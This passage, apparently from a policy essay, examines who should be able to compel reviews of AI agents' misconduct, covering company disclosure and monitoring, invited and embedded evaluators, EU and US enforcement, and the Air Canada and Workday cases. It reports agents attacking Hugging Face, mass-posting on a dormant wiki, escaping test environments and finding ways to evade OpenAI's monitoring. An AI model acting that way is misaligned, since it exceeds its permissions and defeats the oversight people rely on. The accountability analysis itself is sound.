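The framework does fill a gap. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to report serious cybersecurity breaches to public authorities within five days of learning of them, and other serious harm within fifteen. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that misbehaviour with no breach and no measurable harm fits neither category. The reports also go to those authorities rather than to the public.

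OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, because it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. With the framework, it published six reports of behaviour it said it had observed in the previous six months. The Indian Express dates one of the incidents to October 2025, which suggests that the company was slow either to notice it or to disclose it. Firm targets for simple cases should help with slow disclosure.

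In Bovens's terms, OpenAI is both the actor and the forum under this arrangement. Its safety staff may question colleagues closely and reach uncomfortable conclusions, but the company still decides whether the answers it has to give are good enough.

### Alerts from the developer to the deployer

OpenAI also watches agents that other businesses build on its models. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automated system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and checks whether the agent is properly interpreting the user's instructions. The system looks at consequential steps, such as accessing sensitive data or deleting something. If it finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation, and the business can arrange to be alerted.

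A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions. It does not prove that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed, and OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work. If the system blocks a request, OpenAI advises the business to stop the agent from acting further, keep the records, and have the user or operator compare what the agent did with what they wanted. It is reasonable for the developer to flag possible problems and the deployer to review them, because the developer's system can monitor the agent continuously and the deployer knows what the task was.

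Coverage depends on how a business connects to the model. The system can stop some conversations and only sends alerts about others. It does not cover one of OpenAI's interfaces, though other safety checks apply there. An alert may give only a general reason or none, for example when the business has arranged for OpenAI not to keep its data. OpenAI says the alerts are not a complete audit history.

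The checks also run separately from the agent's work, so an action may be over before the system reacts. In the email case, the retailer might learn about the phone number only after the email was sent. The alert would go to the retailer's technical staff, who could decide whether to tell the woman mentioned in the delivery notes.

This monitoring is also poorly suited to catching harm that the principal wants, because it compares an agent's conduct with the user's instructions. If a retailer told its agent to deny customers refunds they were owed, an agent that did so would be interpreting its instructions correctly, and the check would be unlikely to flag it.

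### Outsiders by invitation

A company that doubts its own impartiality, or expects the public to doubt it, can ask outsiders to examine its agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their inquiry.

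They worked at OpenAI for six days. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the first return visit, they clarified how OpenAI had assembled the data and ran more experiments. On the second, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out that the earlier set was incomplete. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis.

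OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's internal investigation and planned remedies. The researchers could therefore report what the agents had done but not whether the company had responded properly, which may matter more to anyone worried about a repeat.

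The researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from what they published. It allowed them to publish thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had more than a hundred, and they paraphrased some of the rest for publication. They stated at the top of the published version that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but a statement from the reviewers is better evidence than one from the company.

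The researchers were also short of time. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable. A longer stay would have helped, but they could not insist on one.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in a separate exercise that summer, METR and Redwood found several ways agents could have escaped OpenAI's internal monitoring. The finding supports invited review, since OpenAI learned of flaws in its safeguards that its own staff had apparently missed. The public learned less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

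### Evaluators inside the company

Both inquiries lasted a few days or weeks. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer arrangements, in which outside evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams have. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as still off limits. METR may publish on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

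This is the highest of three levels. Evaluators on the lowest level do narrower studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those on the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator on the highest level when Anthropic announced the scheme.

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest thing to a trigger right that an outsider has under the second view. Its staff can investigate an incident and publish what they find even against Anthropic's wishes, but they have no duty to take up anyone's complaint. They also have no access to customer data, which is a serious limit in everyday incidents. If the retailer's agent ran on Claude, the email and the delivery notes would presumably count as customer data, so METR could study the model's general tendency to disclose personal details but could not open the log of what happened to the woman.

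In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

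Apollo's terms show how detailed the limits can be. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

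### The reviewed company sets the terms

Critics object that a company under review should not choose what its reviewers examine. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of its subject, or let it offer each assessor different terms. The choice of subject can matter more than any redaction, because readers can see a redaction and question it, but a report doesn't show them which investigations were never commissioned. The blogger thezvi notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

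Limits on conversation with employees have a similar effect. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. The assessors will not have access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety employees, including the technical contact for the outside researchers on the Hugging Face inquiry. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information with outside collaborators. He thinks the dismissals may make other staff more guarded.

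OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. It has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under an accord with the White House, so goodwill is not its only reason for running the programme.

The more general reply to the critics is that outside reviewers depend on developers' cooperation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting researchers after the next serious incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

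The footnote supports both sides. OpenAI's two further invitations gave the researchers better data than the first agreement had provided, and a company answering a legal demand might have handed over only the minimum. But the footnote also shows reviewers tempering their work to protect future access, as critics of invited review would predict. Better researchers or more generous terms would not remove this pressure, because the company could still refuse access next time.

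The need for cooperation is therefore a good reason to keep inviting outside reviewers, but it doesn't justify requiring an invitation for every review. If someone else could compel a basic inquiry after a serious incident, a company would still have reasons to offer more than the minimum, such as wanting its own account of events to be credible. Reviewers would also have less reason to fear offending the company.

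According to Infobae, Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison fits their daily work fairly well, since both groups sit among employees and look for problems before they affect the public. It fits the source of their authority less well, because regulators send the bank examiners, while Anthropic chose METR.

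## Third view: a public authority should decide, and others should only inform it

Bank examiners can demand a bank's records because they act for a public authority. Under the third view, AI agents would face similar supervision, and a regulator, or a public lawyer such as an attorney general, would decide which incidents to examine. The furniture retailer, its AI supplier, the customer who received the email and the woman in the delivery notes could all send information, and the law might require the companies to do so, but none of them could make the authority open a case.

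This view has an advantage when one company is the principal, developer and deployer, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The outside researchers who looked into that attack worked within limits that OpenAI set, whereas a public authority can set the limits of its own review.

### Why one body should choose

The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, illustrates how much an authority can demand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it to extend the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. For the AI systems it supervises, the Office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and keep any data an investigation may need. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal the building. A company that refuses may owe up to 5% of its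 average daily income for each day it refuses, which could be €500,000 a day for a company that takes in €10 million a day. The researchers at OpenAI had to point out that their set of transcripts was incomplete and could only hope to get the rest. An authority with these powers could have ordered the company to provide the full set and fined it for leaving anything out.

An authority can also set priorities. Suppose it has the staff for 50 investigations a year and receives 3,000 complaints, 400 of them about agents that copy strangers' details into emails. If every complainant could compel a review, the first 50 complaints would use up the year's capacity. An authority that chooses its own cases can cover the 400 with a single investigation of the model behind those agents and still have capacity for 49 others.

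Supporters add that a public body can treat like cases alike. Whether a private person pursues a claim depends on having time, a lawyer and a loss worth suing over, so two people with the same injury may get very different results. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on the promises it accepts from companies, naming the parties, so companies can see how it treated earlier cases.

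A public body may also be better at handling complaints made in bad faith. A rival shop might complain about the retailer's agent, hoping to learn what the retailer pays suppliers. The AI Office could investigate without sharing any information with the rival, because it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act.

Only some of these arguments bear on who should start a review. The power to compel evidence is a reason for an authority to conduct reviews, but it could use that power just as well in a case that someone else had forced it to open. Secrecy rules can likewise deal with a rival that starts a review to pry. The argument about priorities does bear on who should start a review, because an authority cannot set priorities if it must take every case.

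### A right to complain and a right to a decision

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on the market follow the rules. The complainant need not have been harmed, so both the recipient of the email and the woman whose number it disclosed may complain.

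The complainant gets little in return. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The article doesn't require an investigation or a reply, though a country's procedures might provide for a reply. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, the explanatory passage for the article, describes an entitlement to lodge a complaint and leaves other remedies to existing law.

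Article 85 entitles the woman in the delivery notes to have her letter considered, but the law could have given her more. With a right to an answer, she could find out whether the authority will investigate and, if not, why. With a right to an investigation, she could make it look at the retailer's logs. With a right to a decision, she could make it rule on whether the retailer broke the law, and she could probably challenge the ruling in court.

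In the July amendments, European legislators gave national authorities a stronger right than members of the public have. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office then has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome. When a member of the public complains, the Office "may" use its powers.

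The company under investigation also has more rights than the complainant. It sees the Office's preliminary findings before a decision against it, can negotiate access to the file, and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to cancel or reduce a fine. The amendments give the complainant no equivalent role, which is consistent with the third view.

A more basic problem for the woman is that the retailer may not have broken the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and an agent that answers emails about wardrobes is unlikely to be one. Her phone number is personal data, so data protection law fits her complaint better, and the AI Act leaves that law in place.

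She would also have to find the right office. If the retailer's supplier built both the model and the agent, the AI Office alone supervises the supplier under the Act, while a national authority supervises the retailer. If another company built the agent on the supplier's model, a national authority would normally supervise that company too. A data protection regulator could also be involved, so three public bodies could each handle part of the case, whereas the argument for this view assumes a single decision-maker.

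### What companies must report

An authority that chooses its own cases first has to hear about them. The AI Act relies heavily on companies to report them, and the reporting chain is easiest to follow with a high-risk system. Suppose the retailer also uses an agent to screen job applicants, and the agent has been rejecting people who took parental leave.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it in use. If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider "immediately" and then inform the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that in draft guidance from the European Commission, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

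*Article 73* of the AI Act requires the provider to report to the authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. A provider could delay this by being slow to look for a link, so it must also report within 15 days of when it or the deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is important for software, since retraining the screening agent might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

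The authority must take appropriate measures under EU product rules within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, which here might include an equality regulator.

Oddly, a report from the company does more to oblige the authority to act than a complaint from a rejected applicant. There are practical reasons for this, since a company admitting to a serious incident is usually worth believing, and the authority can't know in advance whether an applicant is right. But it means that the strongest trigger in the Act depends on the company, which has the most to lose from using it. If nobody at the retailer or its supplier notices and reports the pattern, the applicant can complain under Article 85 and hope that the authority takes an interest.

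Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73. The code of practice that OpenAI signed sets five-day and fifteen-day deadlines for these reports.

The code does not cover misbehaviour that involves no breach and no measurable harm, and an incident on a German-language wiki appears to have fallen into that gap. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the then-dormant site. OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment, not as a security incident, and Reuters reported that its leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed it. Legislators could widen the code's categories, but they would have to describe in advance the kinds of misbehaviour they want reported,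 and they would have been unlikely to include mass posting on an abandoned wiki.

### Which European rules apply now

The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They left Article 85 alone, and the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* has the original wording. As of early December 2026, the position is as follows:

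| Provision | Who informs whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complains to an authority | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to an authority | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026, probably with little effect yet |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems inform the provider and the authority | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
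| Article 55 and the code of practice | Developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office | The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025 |

Article 73 probably has little effect because it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates. Even then, systems already on the market won't have to follow the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the retailer's supplier starts selling its screening agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the reporting chain may never cover it.

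A person in the EU can now complain about an AI agent, but most of the duties that an authority would enforce have not yet taken effect.

### Attorneys general in the United States

American lawmakers often give the public authority's role to an attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state or of the federal government. The AI laws that Colorado, Texas, California and New York passed in 2024 and 2025 originally relied mainly on the state attorney general for enforcement. Under such a law, someone who suspects a breach can write to the attorney general, who decides whether to investigate and whether to sue.

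Attorneys general have already acted without new laws on agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, fifteen states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, describes existing laws that could apply to an agent's conduct, including consumer protection statutes that attorneys general already enforce against unfair or deceptive business practices.

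A federal bill would give them a more specific tool. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally applies to people who break into a computer intentionally or knowingly, and intent or knowledge is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

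The bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* would change this. A company that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The US and state attorneys general could sue to stop either the company or the developer. Hawley said when he previewed the bill that prosecutors could also bring charges, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

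Victims might also be able to sue. Dickinson Wright points out that the existing hacking law lets anyone who has lost at least $5,000 bring a civil claim. If the bill's lower standard of fault extended to those claims, a company in Hugging Face's position could go to court without waiting for an attorney general. The woman in the delivery notes could not sue this way, because the retailer's agent had permission to read the notes and so hacked nothing. She would also struggle to show a loss of $5,000. The bill faces the same January deadline as Senator Warner's.

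Hawley has supported both public and private enforcement rather than settling on public enforcement as a principle. He has led a bill on chatbots and children that, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call, would create criminal penalties, which public prosecutors enforce. He also joined Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in proposing to let individuals sue AI companies over the use of their personal data and creative work. In a statement published by Hawley's office, Blumenthal said consumers need their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

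### Too few people to look

The most practical objection is that authorities are short of staff. EU countries had to choose their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission warned that it could start legal proceedings against any that did not. Almost a year later, the July amendments cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The amendments also call for the AI Office to have adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but this is subject to the normal budget process and they give no number.

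The speed and scale that make agents hard for a principal to monitor also make this shortage worse. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A regulator would presumably have to use AI systems to watch agents, as companies already do, or depend on what others tell it.

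Supporters can reply that somebody has to set priorities because staff are scarce. The AI Office can also stretch its resources by appointing outside experts and auditors, borrowing investigators from national authorities with their agreement, and charging a company that broke the rules for the cost of the case. These powers help more with a large investigation than with the daily work of reading complaints. The Office can recover its costs only where it finds a breach, so it has to pay from its own budget to sort the 3,000 letters.

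### Who sets the priorities

Choosing among cases is partly technical but also political. Most state attorneys general are elected, and Florida's lawsuit suggests how one may use the freedom to choose. The state alleges that AI agents have bypassed guardrails and escaped their test environments. It also asks a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, and from offering it to minors in Florida. Both requests may be reasonable. But Hugging Face would probably have framed the case differently, and a family worried about a child's use of a chatbot might have left out the hacking.

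Political discretion can also lead to inaction. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation, so a federal attorney general whom he can dismiss might make little use of the Hawley–Murphy bill. Its sponsors have partly guarded against this by also letting some fifty state attorneys general sue, so a company with political allies in some of those offices could still be sued by others. But this can make enforcement less consistent. A developer could face different demands from Florida and California over the same incident, although treating like cases alike was supposed to be an advantage of public enforcement.

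The usual protection against political choices is to make authorities explain themselves. Publishing decisions helps, but it mainly covers cases that an authority has opened. The public can read why the AI Office fined a company and compare the fine with others, but there may be no published explanation when the office doesn't act on a complaint.

### Taking an authority to court for doing nothing

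If an authority ignores a complaint, the complainant might ask a judge to make it act. Lawyers call this judicial review of inaction, and it is the main reply to the objection that an authority with no duty to investigate may never investigate.

American courts have been reluctant to review an authority's refusal to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of the drugs, arguing that it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency has to weigh its resources, its chances of success and its other priorities. Congress can override that presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. A complainant's chances in court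 therefore depend heavily on how the statute describes the authority's duty.

Article 85 of the AI Act would be hard for a judge to enforce, because an authority could show that it took a complaint into account by producing a note that somebody had read it. The duty in Article 73 to take appropriate measures within seven days is firmer because it sets a deadline, though "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. The four-month rule for requests between authorities would be the easiest to enforce, because a judge would only have to check whether the AI Office gave its reasons in time.

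Legislators could extend that rule to people whom an agent's conduct has affected. The authority would still choose which cases to investigate, and a judge who found its reasons inadequate could tell it to reconsider without ordering it to open a case. This would preserve most of what supporters of public enforcement want, though the authority would lose some of its discretion because it would have to justify its refusals to people like the woman in the delivery notes.

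The cost would be moderate. If each of the 3,000 complaints took an hour to read and answer, the authority would need about two extra members of staff. Answering a difficult complaint carefully would take much longer, and some complainants would go to court over the reply. But many complaints would concern the same few faults, and the 400 people writing about strangers' details in emails could all receive the same explanation.

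## Fourth view: people affected should be able to compel a review

Under the third view, an authority could read the letter from the woman mentioned in the delivery notes and do nothing more. Under the fourth, she could require the retailer, a regulator or a court to examine what the agent did with her phone number, even if none of them thought the case worth examining. The customer who received the email would have no such right, because the email did him no harm.

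### Who counts as affected

The moral case rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the principle is appealing because people with no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control. Political theorists have mostly used the principle to ask who should vote, a use that soon raises problems.

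In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) recount the doubts of Robert Dahl, the political scientist who gave the principle its best-known modern wording. Residents of one city have different stakes in its schools and its zoning, so the principle might give them a vote on one and not the other. It could also reach very far, giving petrol buyers a say in OPEC's decisions, for example. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

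Robert Goodin accepted conclusions of this kind in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that nobody can choose the voters by asking whom a decision will actually affect, because that depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who they are. Everyone whom the decision might possibly affect would have to be included, so nearly everyone in the world would get a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

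Goodin's circle does not arise for a review, because a review comes after the event. The email has been sent and contains one woman's number, so nobody has to guess whom it might have affected. She is also asking for much less than a vote, since an answer about her phone number gives her no control over how the retailer sells wardrobes. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle, as a "tripwire", that is close to what the fourth view needs. Under it, there is reason to investigate if a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no way to influence it.

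Even in hindsight, it can be unclear who should count as affected. If the retailer's agent answers customers so well that a rival shop loses business, it has affected the rival without wronging it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects more generally that arguments from the principle leave unclear what is supposed to be wrong with being affected. A workable right to compel a review would therefore have to specify which interests it protects, such as privacy, money owed or fair consideration for a job, and any such list would leave out some real harms.

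The size of a person's stake could also matter. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses whether people should get more voting weight on decisions that affect them more. Unequal votes are hard to defend in a democracy, but it seems reasonable to give people with more at stake a more thorough review. The woman might get a written explanation within a month, while someone who lost a job offer might get a full reconsideration.

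### One traveller and one chatbot

This view also has a practical case, which doesn't depend on the moral one. The person who delegates a task is often not the person who needs a remedy. A principal wants a review to make the agent work properly in future, while the person the agent harmed wants back the refund, interview or private number they lost.

Air Canada's dispute with Jake Moffatt shows how much those aims can differ, even when the company admits the mistake. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought the outward and return tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on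 17 November, within the 90 days.

In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. That review was adequate for Air Canada's purposes, but the airline still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt then took the claim to the small claims tribunal without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that customers had no reason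 to know which part of the site to trust, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The case was unusually easy to bring. Moffatt was a customer, so the duty of care was clear, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline told the tribunal nothing about the kind of chatbot it used. Rivers could decide the claim without that information, so Rivers didn't explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or how many other grieving travellers received it. The tribunal had the power to order a party to do or stop doing something, but Moffatt had asked for a refund and it ordered a payment.

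### What existing rights compel

Someone who did not buy anything from the company has to look for a right in legislation. The main ones differ in what they oblige the company or the court to do:

| Right | Who can use it | What it compels |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means | In most permitted cases, a human must step in, hear the person's view and let them contest the decision |
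| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, on automated decisions | Someone subject to a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | The company must give information, hear objections, provide human intervention and allow a challenge |
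| The same UK Act, on complaints | Someone who thinks a company has mishandled their personal data | The company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days, make appropriate enquiries and report the outcome |
| Private right of action | Someone whom a statute allows to sue | A court must deal with a valid claim |

The GDPR bans companies from making a significant decision about someone solely by automated means unless a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The UK Act drops the general ban, keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, and otherwise relies on the safeguards in the table.

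Both laws leave a gap when a person takes a real part in the decision. If the retailer's screening agent scores job applicants and a manager seriously considers the scores before rejecting any applicants, those rejected may lose the right to human intervention because a human has already intervened. Article 86 partly fills the gap because it covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person made them. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start in December 2027.

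According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a serious objection to human review if the reviewer only second-guesses a score, but a weaker one if the applicant supplies information the agent didn't have, such as the fact that a gap in her employment was parental leave. If the complaint is that the agent treats a whole group badly, testing the agent would be more useful than having another person read one application.

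In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give individuals a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair hearing. They observe that American proposals concentrate on rules for whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments, and they want the individual right to supplement those rules. One precedent they examine is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets credit card holders dispute a charge. The card company must investigate a proper written dispute and resolve it within two billing cycles, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Private companies have handled complaints under that duty for decades, so a right for individuals to compel an inquiry would not be new.

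### Contesting a decision and reviewing conduct

A right to contest a decision is narrower than a right to have an agent's conduct reviewed. Suppose the applicant who took parental leave challenges her rejection, and a manager reads her application and invites her to an interview. The agent may still go on rejecting everybody else who took leave, because her challenge concerned only her own result and not the agent's pattern of decisions.

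Article 22 doesn't help the woman in the delivery notes, because the agent exposed her number without making a decision about her that she could contest. An agent that deletes a stranger's files or breaks into a server likewise makes no decision that the victim could ask a human to reconsider.

Data protection law gives her better options. In the UK she could use the complaints rule, which would require the retailer to make enquiries and tell her what it found. The retailer would be investigating itself, but at her request. In the EU she could sue under the GDPR for compensation if the disclosure caused her harm, financial or otherwise. A court would then have to examine how the number got into the email, at least as far as her claim required.

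### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most ambitious attempt so far to use one person's complaint to examine how an AI system behaves in general. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Some of its screening tools may not be AI agents, but the case concerns what happens when companies delegate a task to software and the results affect people outside those companies.

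Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that the laws cover employers and employment agencies, and that it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the main claims proceed because those laws also cover an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does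 this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so apparently nobody would be liable if the vendor were exempt too.

The judge also refused to distinguish between software and a person performing a task, and looked instead at the function the employer had delegated. The ruling gives job applicants a way to sue the company that built the tool without going through the deployer. A fault affecting many employers would lie with that company. The judge decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible enough to proceed.

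In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty and invite them to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave its victims uninformed. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

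By then the case had lost its government support. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the case. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended that. The applicants' main claims rest on that theory, but they could continue because they had their own right to sue. This is the best evidence for the fourth view over the third, since an authority that chose its own cases would probably have dropped this one.

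The applicants won two further rulings in the summer of 2026. In June the judge let claims under California law go ahead even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. The applicants had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

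In September the applicants asked the judge to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. A class action can cover everyone who fits its description, whereas people have to sign up to join the existing age collective. On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked the judge to dissolve the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that employers choose which features to switch on and their own staff decide whom to reject. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI scored them. It adds that the applicants' sworn statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether the employer had enabled a disputed feature (112 employers) or had not (nearly 500).

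If that comparison holds up, it would be a problem for the applicants, though similar experiences among people who chose to give statements can't show how the tools treat applicants in general. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After more than three years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. But the lawsuit has already revealed how one tool grades applicants and how many of the employers in the dispute had switched on the features, neither of which an applicant could have learned by asking.

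### After an agent breaks in

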